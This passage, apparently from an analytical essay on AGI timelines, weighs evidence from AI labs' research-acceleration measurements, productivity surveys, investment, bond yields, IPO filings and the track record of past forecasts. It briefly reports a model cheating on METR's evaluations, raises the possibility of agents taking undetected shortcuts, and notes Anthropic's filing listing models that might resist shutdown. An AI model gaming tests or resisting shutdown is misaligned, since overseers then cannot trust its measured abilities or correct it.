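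Requiring a doubling to be *sustained* also makes a large difference. For the Mythos Preview card in April, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its models' capability scores before a chosen model and another line after it. With the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.9-fold increase. With the break at Opus 4.6, released the following February, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, more than a fourfold increase. The second estimate depends heavily on a single jump over two months. After that jump, an executive could honestly say that progress had become drastically faster, even if a researcher thought it too early to call it a new rate.

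Anthropic did not attribute the jump to AI doing research. It wrote that early claims of large research gains from Mythos Preview had not held up, and that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. METR's later investigation partly supports Anthropic's account of the cause, since METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late-2025 acceleration.

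METR's November estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors* and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it. But METR's 1.9-fold estimate includes acceleration from every cause, while the threshold counts only AI's contribution. The earlier calculation put AI's effect at about 1.7-fold, and applying the same 80% share to METR's confidence interval gives a range from 1.4 to 2.4. A doubling is well within that range but above its middle. METR's other analyses, including the much lower figure for all developers' models, would widen the range.

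METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models, Bot Mutiny reports. In a response reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy. The executives, the researchers and the outside investigators agree that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but they disagree about how much.

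### Staff who think they work twelve times as fast

Anthropic has asked its staff about their own productivity since at least November 2025, when Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included a survey of how its employees used the model. The answers have risen quickly:

| When | Who answered | Model | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | heavy users | Opus 4.5 | median 2 times |
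| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Mythos Preview | median about 4 times |
| Mid-2026 | users of the model | Mythos 5 | about 6 times |
| October 2026 | users of the most capable internal model | unreleased | average about 12 times |

The figures for March come from gentic.news, and those for mid-2026 and October from The Indian Express. They don't form a proper series, although read as one they would imply a doubling about every four months. Anthropic asked different groups, and it asked about output in March but about productivity in October. A few enthusiasts can also raise an average more easily than a median.

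Anthropic itself discounts some of these answers. According to TokenFeed, the company believes the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold. Fortune (2026) reported that in June its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, a figure Anthropic said almost certainly overstated the real gain. The Decoder adds that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

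People can work much faster without their projects finishing much sooner. If an experiment takes two days of programming and then eight days of waiting for a model to train, programming twelve times as fast makes the experiment finish only 1.2 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR distrusted the October polls for the same reason, because one person working faster is not the same as the whole company speeding up. METR also said that staff had put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae.

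The surveys are therefore consistent with METR's estimate of the company's pace but provide little independent support for it. They would be more useful if Anthropic asked the same people the same question every few months and compared the answers with how long their projects took.

### The forecast Anthropic gave the White House

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei's definition of the term includes Nobel-level ability and weeks of unsupervised work. No system card reports a direct test for this definition, but Anthropic's later documents cover several parts of it.

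Developers' technical assessments show fast progress in AI systems' abilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared models with its own researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. Gentic.news reports that the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

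Models appear to have made much less progress towards working alone. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". This is compatible with the 64% figure, because choosing one step in a session someone else set up is a small part of a researcher's job. Gentic.news reports that people were still better at deciding which problems matter and recognising when an approach had reached a dead end.

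A system that can't replace Anthropic's own researchers would hardly meet Amodei's definition, so the July finding counts against arrival at the early end of the window. It is weaker evidence about early 2027, because Opus 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model even when it came out, and the three unreleased models that METR heard about finished training that month or later. In November METR still found that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, but it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. This is progress in the direction Anthropic forecast, but the submission was about a finished system, and none had appeared by November, when the early part of the window had already arrived.

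### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

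These two claims are compatible, because human interns need help too. But the definition doesn't state how often the system has to succeed, and that makes a large difference. OpenAI's November update, described earlier, put its agents' success rates for October at 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR uses, these two figures imply:

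| Length of task for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| about 2¼ hours | 50% |
| three 8-hour days | 17% |

The first row agrees with Ramez Naam's estimate of OpenAI's 80% horizon. The last row extrapolates well beyond the two figures and could easily be wrong. OpenAI says that its system does tasks lasting several days, while Naam says that it is reliable only for about a quarter of an hour. The calculation still shows how both could be right about the same agents. A researcher who can discard five bad attempts for every good one would find such a system useful, but one who has to check each attempt by hand might not.

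The success rates in OpenAI's September post are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR did not consider any estimate of the model's time horizon reliable. If agents took similar shortcuts in OpenAI's research and the classifier missed them, the success rates would be too high. OpenAI reduced this risk by leaving out tasks whose outcome was unclear.

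OpenAI's best-known figure is that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a failed run adds as much to the total as a successful run of the same length.

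The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

OpenAI's researchers were fairly cautious about what this activity means. They reported a record number of experiments per person in August but noted that their supply of compute had grown too. They expected overall progress to be slower than their measures of activity suggested, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced. The clearest sign of practical help was that fewer people came to the office hours several teams held to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them.

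OpenAI's target for March 2028, an automated researcher, is much harder than its first goal, the intern. An automated researcher would presumably need to do many of the tasks that the intern still needs people for, and OpenAI has not published success rates for those tasks. Reaching the first goal on time is some evidence that OpenAI can judge its near-term progress, though the evidence would be stronger if someone outside the company had decided whether the goal was met.

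### What AGI meant in OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and left OpenAI's board to decide when AGI had arrived. In a lawsuit filed in 2024, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 already qualified as AGI, which would have put it outside the licence. His claim is a litigant's argument, not an internal assessment by OpenAI.

In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI, as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. A company could reach that figure by selling a limited but useful product to enough people, or miss it with a far more capable product if competitors charged less. Forecasting when AGI will arrive under this definition would therefore involve predicting business conditions as much as technical progress.

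Under revised terms announced in October 2025, OpenAI's board could no longer declare AGI alone, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. According to Greg Brockman, AGI no longer had any contractual consequences by the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. His statement that OpenAI had reached AGI therefore had no contractual effect, and no panel had to examine it. The change removed one financial reason to declare AGI early or late, but it also removed the only outside check on the claim.

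In June 2025 WIRED reported on an unpublished paper by OpenAI researchers, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, which rated AI systems on a scale to try to avoid a single definition of AGI. The researchers put OpenAI's technology at the time mostly on the lowest level, where a system does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. They didn't predict when OpenAI would reach the higher levels. Altman had said that January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. This doesn't contradict the paper, since a company can believe it knows how to build AGI when it has done little of the work, but the paper would have given readers of his statement a better idea of how much work remained.

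### Why the accounts differ

In most of these cases, executives are talking about where their companies are heading, while a system card describes what one model could do when the company tested it. The public statements are also vague. Altman said in 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and in January 2026 Jan Leike of Anthropic said that "the recursive self-improvement process has begun", referring to the feedback loop described earlier, according to Common Dreams. A month later, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's research. Leike's claim could still be true, because a process can begin at any level above zero, but for the same reason a forecaster can learn little from it.

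Another possibility is that executives respond to the latest jump, while technical staff wait until they have enough data to call it a trend. If so, the technical estimates should catch up when a jump lasts. Anthropic's estimates rose during the autumn from at least 1.5 to 1.7, and METR's was 1.9 once it included newer models. The rise fits this explanation well, although "at least 1.5" was a minimum, so the best estimate may never have been that low. The explanation can't account for the August risk report, where Anthropic had the same data for both versions and still gave the public less information about how close it was to two.

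Incentives could explain that difference, but they don't all have the same effect. An executive who says AI is advancing quickly may attract investors and staff. Employees who write a system card may have reason to claim less, because crossing a threshold can bring new safety duties and awkward questions about whether the company should continue. A company also gains by keeping its methods from competitors. McCandlish admitted that commercial sensitivity was one reason for the redactions in METR's report.

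Critics have accused companies of exaggerating the danger for profit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulations that would suit the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei were sincere. In June 2026 Fortune noted that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its research measurements on the same weekend in September that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

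A call to slow down is an unusual way to advertise a product, but it can still make the product look good by implying that it is extremely powerful. Whether Amodei sincerely believes that powerful AI is a year away or has a financial reason to say so, his call to slow down doesn't show whether that date is right.

Outsiders could more easily distinguish incentives from the other explanations if they had the information the executives had when they spoke. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version of METR's existing report.

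## What investors say and what market prices imply

Investors in AI companies sometimes see accounts and plans that the public does not, and they lose money if they are badly wrong. Only a few have published dates for AGI, but economists have tried to infer investors' expectations from what they buy and how much they pay.

### Investors who name a year

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, made the best-known of these forecasts in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued for it by counting tenfold increases in effective compute.

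1. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by about 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner compared the change in ability to a preschooler becoming a clever high-school student.
2. Compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. He expected them to add another three to six by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five.
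3. Developers would also remove what he called hobbles, by giving models tools, memory and time to work, so that a chatbot became more like a remote colleague.
4. A second jump as large as the first would take the clever student to the level of an AI researcher.

Aschenbrenner's target is fairly clear, since by AGI he mainly meant a model that could do an AI researcher's or engineer's job. His count of orders of magnitude has also held up. The 10.7-fold annual growth that Alexander took from Epoch AI comes to 4.1 orders of magnitude over four years, which is within Aschenbrenner's range but below his best guess. The last step, from compute to school ages, is the weak part, because school ages are not a scale of machine ability and nobody has shown that equal increases in compute produce equal gains in ability.

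Aschenbrenner also thought that if AGI had not arrived by about 2030, the wait would be much longer, because developers can't keep multiplying their spending quickly once it becomes large relative to a whole economy. A forecaster who accepts this argument can't simply postpone the predicted date by a year each time it passes.

Masayoshi Son runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2024 he predicted AI one to ten times as smart as people by 2030 and 10,000 times as smart by 2035. Going from ten times to 10,000 times in five years would require smartness to double about every six months, but Son gave no unit for measuring it. That October he estimated that the 2035 system would need 200 million chips and $9 trillion. This is about $45,000 a chip, a believable price if it includes buildings and power, but he did not explain why 200 million chips would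 be enough.

The *State of AI Report 2026*, from the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, includes an "AGI 2027" prediction. The firm usefully grades its old predictions in later editions, but a grade for this one will mean little unless readers can tell what would have counted as AGI.

### Why companies buy so many chips

Building data centres costs far more than making a prediction. In February 2026 Bloomberg put the year's combined capital spending plans at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $650 billion, and those plans later increased. SpaceX, which owns xAI, spent $7.72 billion on AI in the first quarter, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Anthropic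 has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

These sums show that somebody expects a large return, but companies with very different beliefs about AGI could spend the same amount. Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $100 billion on data centres.

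- It might see a 10% chance that they lead to an AGI worth $2 trillion to it, an expected gain of $200 billion.
- It might think AGI is impossible but expect customers to pay $130 billion for coding assistants.
- It might expect only $80 billion from customers, but also expect to lose $50 billion of its existing business to a rival if it doesn't build.

In all three cases it builds, and an outsider sees the same order for chips.

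Executives have openly given the third reason. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg combined the first and third reasons in September 2025, when he said he would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late for superintelligence.

There is also good evidence for the second. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and much of it came from customers who use Claude for programming, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that at the end of June the company still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised in total. A company whose customers cover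 most of its costs has reason to keep buying chips even if it doesn't believe in AGI.

The timing of the payments could in principle be more informative than their total. Only $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments, about 8%, is due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest extends through 2045. Someone who expected AGI in a year might still sign contracts like these if they also expected to sell its services for the following twenty years, but not if they thought nothing after its arrival mattered.

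SpaceX's role in one of these deals is harder to reconcile with a very near date. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity, under terms that run into 2029. Musk had said in January that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2027 at the latest. If he expected xAI to build that system, one might expect him to keep the chips for it. But he may have had more chips than xAI could use, or wanted the money.

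Modest spending would not show that a company doubts AGI, either. Amodei said in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought enough compute for the growth he expected and the revenue came even a year late.

### Forecasts and spending in a circle

Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as useful evidence because investors are making informed bets with their own money. They also write that forecasting models increasingly shape investment in AI. If investors buy chips because of a forecast, and forecasters then treat the purchases as evidence, each group partly relies on the other.

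This circle has two effects, one of which is real. If a forecast persuades investors to double the money for training, any fixed compute requirement comes one doubling closer. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a doubling takes about six and a half months, so the forecast has brought AGI forward by that much. This modest gain disappears if AGI depends on a new idea instead of more chips.

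The other effect is double counting. An investor who bought shares in a chipmaker after reading *Situational Awareness* has added no information to its argument. Sarma and colleagues' two points are compatible only if some investors have reasons of their own, such as private test results or sales figures.

Investors' reasons are harder to judge when suppliers invest in their own customers. Observer reports that Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the partners in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google and $31 billion with Microsoft, so some of the money will return to the investors as sales. But $26 billion is less than 3% of Anthropic's commitments, and the company needs paying customers to cover most of the rest. A bank that buys a coding assistant probably cares more about whether the code works than about when AGI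 will arrive. Revenue is therefore better evidence than investment that AI is useful, but neither shows when AGI will arrive.

### What interest rates should do if AGI is near

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates would be high if most savers expected AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction soon. A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation.

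The argument starts with ordinary saving. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead in ten years have less reason to save too. Either way they lend less and want to borrow more, so the interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. A standard formula for this is

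*r* ≈ ρ + γ*g* + δ

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills them. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no chance of catastrophe, the rate is about 3%. If everyone expected 30% growth next year, it would be about 31%. If they expected 2% growth and a 10% chance of extinction, it would be about 13%.

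Few people are certain of either outcome, so this example uses probabilities. A bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years costs $41.20 today at an interest rate of 3% a year above inflation. If there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to collect the money, the bond is worth half as much. A buyer who pays $20.60 then earns 5.4% a year above inflation if humanity survives.

| Chance of boom or catastrophe | Price today | Yearly real return |
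|---|---|---|
| 0% | $41.20 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $37.08 | 3.4% |
| 25% | $30.90 | 4.0% |
| 50% | $20.60 | 5.4% |
| 90% | $4.12 | 11.2% |

A boom gives almost the same numbers. If growth jumps from 2% to 30% after ten years, people end up about 128 times richer than they would have been, so the $100 hardly matters to them.

Actual rates have been much lower than those in the bottom rows. US government 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 1.5% after inflation in early 2023 and about 2.5% in late 2025. Chow and colleagues concluded that either explosive growth and extinction are probably decades away, or investors are badly wrong.

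The table shows that the evidence is weaker against moderate beliefs. A 10% chance of upheaval adds less than half a percentage point, which is easy to miss among the other things that affect bonds. In this example, a 25% chance would add one point, which matches the rise since 2023, but central banks had also raised rates to fight inflation, and governments were borrowing heavily.

The argument is also about explosive growth and extinction rather than AGI itself. An AGI that met the Forecasting Research Institute's definition but took decades to change the economy would have little effect on these bonds.

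### Bond yields when a new model comes out

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided some of these problems in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at short periods. They compared American bond yields (the yearly returns buyers get at current prices) before and after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, long-term yields should have risen.

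Andrews and Farboodi's "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" finds that US bond yields mostly fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. The drops were large, lasted for weeks and mainly affected long-term bonds. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. In their model, such a fall means that investors lowered their growth expectations, thought extreme outcomes less likely, or both.

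This is surprising, but it doesn't show that investors thought the new models were bad for the economy. Prices respond to the difference between news and expectations, so a good model can lower yields if investors had expected a better one. Workers who fear for their jobs may also save more, which lowers interest rates. There were also few major releases in those two years, and bond prices react constantly to inflation figures and central bank decisions. A movement that lasts for weeks looks more important, but other news has more time to affect it.

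A more general objection is that investors may not have been paying attention. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan to contain the coronavirus. Investors had plenty of information about the epidemic and still failed to act on it. By late 2026, bond traders have almost certainly heard of AGI, but many may not have seriously considered how it would affect a 30-year loan.

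Someone who thinks the market is wrong can bet against long-term bonds. If everybody came to see a 50% chance of upheaval, the bond in the example would lose half its price, and a trader who had bet on the fall would make a large profit. But the trader gets paid only if others change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. Until then the bet costs interest every year, and clients tend to leave a fund that loses money for five years. Nobody could collect after a catastrophe, and the winnings would matter little after a big enough boom. The few people who firmly expect AGI soon also own only a tiny share of a market worth roughly $30 trillion. These are good reasons to doubt that believers could move bond prices alone, but they don't explain why so few other investors have joined the believers.

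### What Anthropic's share price implies

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Explosive growth would raise companies' profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today. A catastrophe would make the shares worthless.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. They closed their first day of trading at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares. Ordinary success could justify that valuation, so it isn't necessarily a bet on AGI. If Anthropic kept 30% of its revenue as profit and investors paid 25 times yearly profit, it would need about $233 billion in yearly revenue. That is 3.4 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and its revenue had grown twelvefold in the previous year.

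Estimates of Anthropic's value also moved for reasons unrelated to AGI. In early October prospective buyers thought the company was worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). After a briefing on its finances they said $1.4 to $1.5 trillion, and after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November they discussed $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. METR published its finding of faster progress at Anthropic that day, so the estimates were falling while some forecasters were moving their dates for AGI earlier.

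### Prospectuses and the risk of a lawsuit

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus in a filing called an S-1. Investors can sue if the filing contains a false statement or leaves out something important. Listed companies have some legal protection when their predictions turn out wrong, but that protection does not cover initial public offerings. Lawyers therefore have good reason to remove a hopeful date for AGI and to list every risk they can identify.

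OpenAI has no public prospectus. It filed confidentially in June 2026, but Altman has signalled that the company would not go ahead because of growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The Paypers expects a listing as early as 2027.

SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it was pursuing a $28.5 trillion market, 93% of it in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The AI part alone equals more than a fifth of the world's yearly output. A market that large makes sense only if AI can do much of the work people are now paid to do. But the figure is what SpaceX and all its competitors could sell, not a forecast of what they will sell by a given year.

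SpaceX's filings and Musk's public statements differ most clearly on another subject, data centres in space. In an earlier filing, SpaceX warned that these rely on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) called this warning far more cautious than Musk's public comments.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing, and it made the filing public on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that these include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist being shut down. SpaceX listed its risks in 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length of Anthropic's list is weak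 evidence about AGI, because companies routinely list everything that could go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the list also includes the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. thezvi thinks the filing plays down the danger, since it mentions extinction only briefly and mostly treats the control of AI as an ordinary engineering problem.

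Anthropic's economic claims are also milder than its chief executive's. In January Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one to two years away. The filing cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will add a total of $22.5 trillion to the world economy by 2031, and describes it as probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. World output is about $118 trillion a year, so one year of 30% growth would add about $35 trillion. Even if the true total is twice IDC's figure, AI would be a very successful technology but would not produce the explosive growth in Chow and colleagues' argument.

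The filing's discussion of the feedback loop is much closer to what executives say elsewhere. thezvi reads it as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic wrote in an amended version that future models may soon cross its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress. Anthropic added that no current model had been found to cross the threshold, that the company had sometimes been slow to notice such accelerations, and that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight.

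Anthropic could be sued if this statement is misleading, so the statement deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. But a company faces greater liability for leaving out a risk than for mentioning one that never happens, and Anthropic said "soon" without giving a year.

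## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. Forecasters have also made many predictions about test scores or company revenue a year or two ahead, and the outcomes of some are already known.

### Twenty years away

In 1958 the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov at chess until 1997, 39 years later. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "substantially be solved" within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting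 a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said he had been misquoted.

Simon's 1965 target was nearly as demanding as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and it was clear enough for his forecast to be proved wrong. But he had no way to measure how far the programs of his day were from reaching it.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, drawn from a collection of 257 predictions about AI. More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no clear difference between the predictions of experts and those of other people. They also found no support for the popular idea that forecasters expect AGI just before their own deaths.

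AI Impacts later corrected the collection and analysed it again. Only six of the forecasts were made before 1980, and those probably put AGI fewer years away than later ones did, so the data can't show that AGI has always been 20 years away. Researchers working on general intelligence expected AGI sooner than other AI researchers did. Public statements gave earlier dates than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people who expect AGI in a century have little reason to write about it.

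Surveys from the period were more cautious than the famous quotations. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human level. Their answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, and the last group could still be right. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy concluded in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016) that the greatest optimism lasted only from about 1956 to 1973, and that people often exaggerate how widespread it was.

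The record is also lopsided because, until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong. Someone who said in 1970 that AGI would take until 2200 may be badly wrong, but nobody can show it yet. The long list of failed dates is therefore good evidence against trusting a confident prediction, but weaker evidence that forecasters as a group are biased towards early dates.

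### Scores and revenue in 2025 and 2026

Short-term forecasts can err in either direction, but most of the recent ones about AI predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters answered in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The largest surprises included language models' scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

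The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind model reached the gold standard that summer. On this question, the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

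A group that expected faster progress forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who had answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for cybersecurity contests (62%, against a result of 82%) and too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems (88%, against a result of 80.9%).

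The last error may have come from flaws in the benchmark, and the forecasters might have been right about the models' abilities. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly could score only about 84%, unless its solutions happened to satisfy the faulty tests.

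The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel was generally too slow:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 23% of experts expected saturation by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | at least 33% soon after the survey of late 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
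| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | median superforecaster: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $105 billion by August 2026 |

Todd reports the FrontierMath result and the revenue forecast, and Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports the revenue result. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after the panel made its forecast, so the test that models nearly completed was slightly different from the one the panel had considered.

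The programming result is based on only 15 problems, as a reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out. GPT-5.2's 33% was therefore five problems, and the forecast of 14% was about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Todd puts the result at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. On either figure, the experts' forecast was about five years too slow, but a difference of a few problems is too small to measure the error precisely.

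Revenue is a different kind of evidence, because customers have to find a model useful enough to pay for. Even the bullish AI Digest group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from using an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies had reached about $6.4 billion by December 2024. But if the forecasters had started from the correct figure and expected revenue to triple, they would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

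The companies were cautious too. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold or less. Together they started the year at about $30 billion. If two-thirds of that was OpenAI's, their plans implied at most about $84 billion by December, a total the companies had passed by August. Their private plans were much less bullish than their leaders' public statements about AGI, though budgets are usually more conservative than forecasts.

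### A theorem expected in 2054

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. A year later, according to Murphy and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd himself estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

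In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In late October Todd wrote that the solution had not been formally validated and that validation could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the prize.

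OpenAI published 722 further manuscripts on 6 October. Many include proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. Even when Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. A mathematician produced the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, so someone could argue that AI did not solve the problem alone.

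If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, researchers' median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late. If the proof fails, the forecast has not yet been proved wrong, though the number of smaller results would still make it look much too late.

Few people predicted this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as an exception for a prediction he made in July 2025. Gary Marcus dismissed the prediction as "pure fantasy". But Marcus also forecast that no system would solve more than four of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as correct.

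### Grading AI 2027

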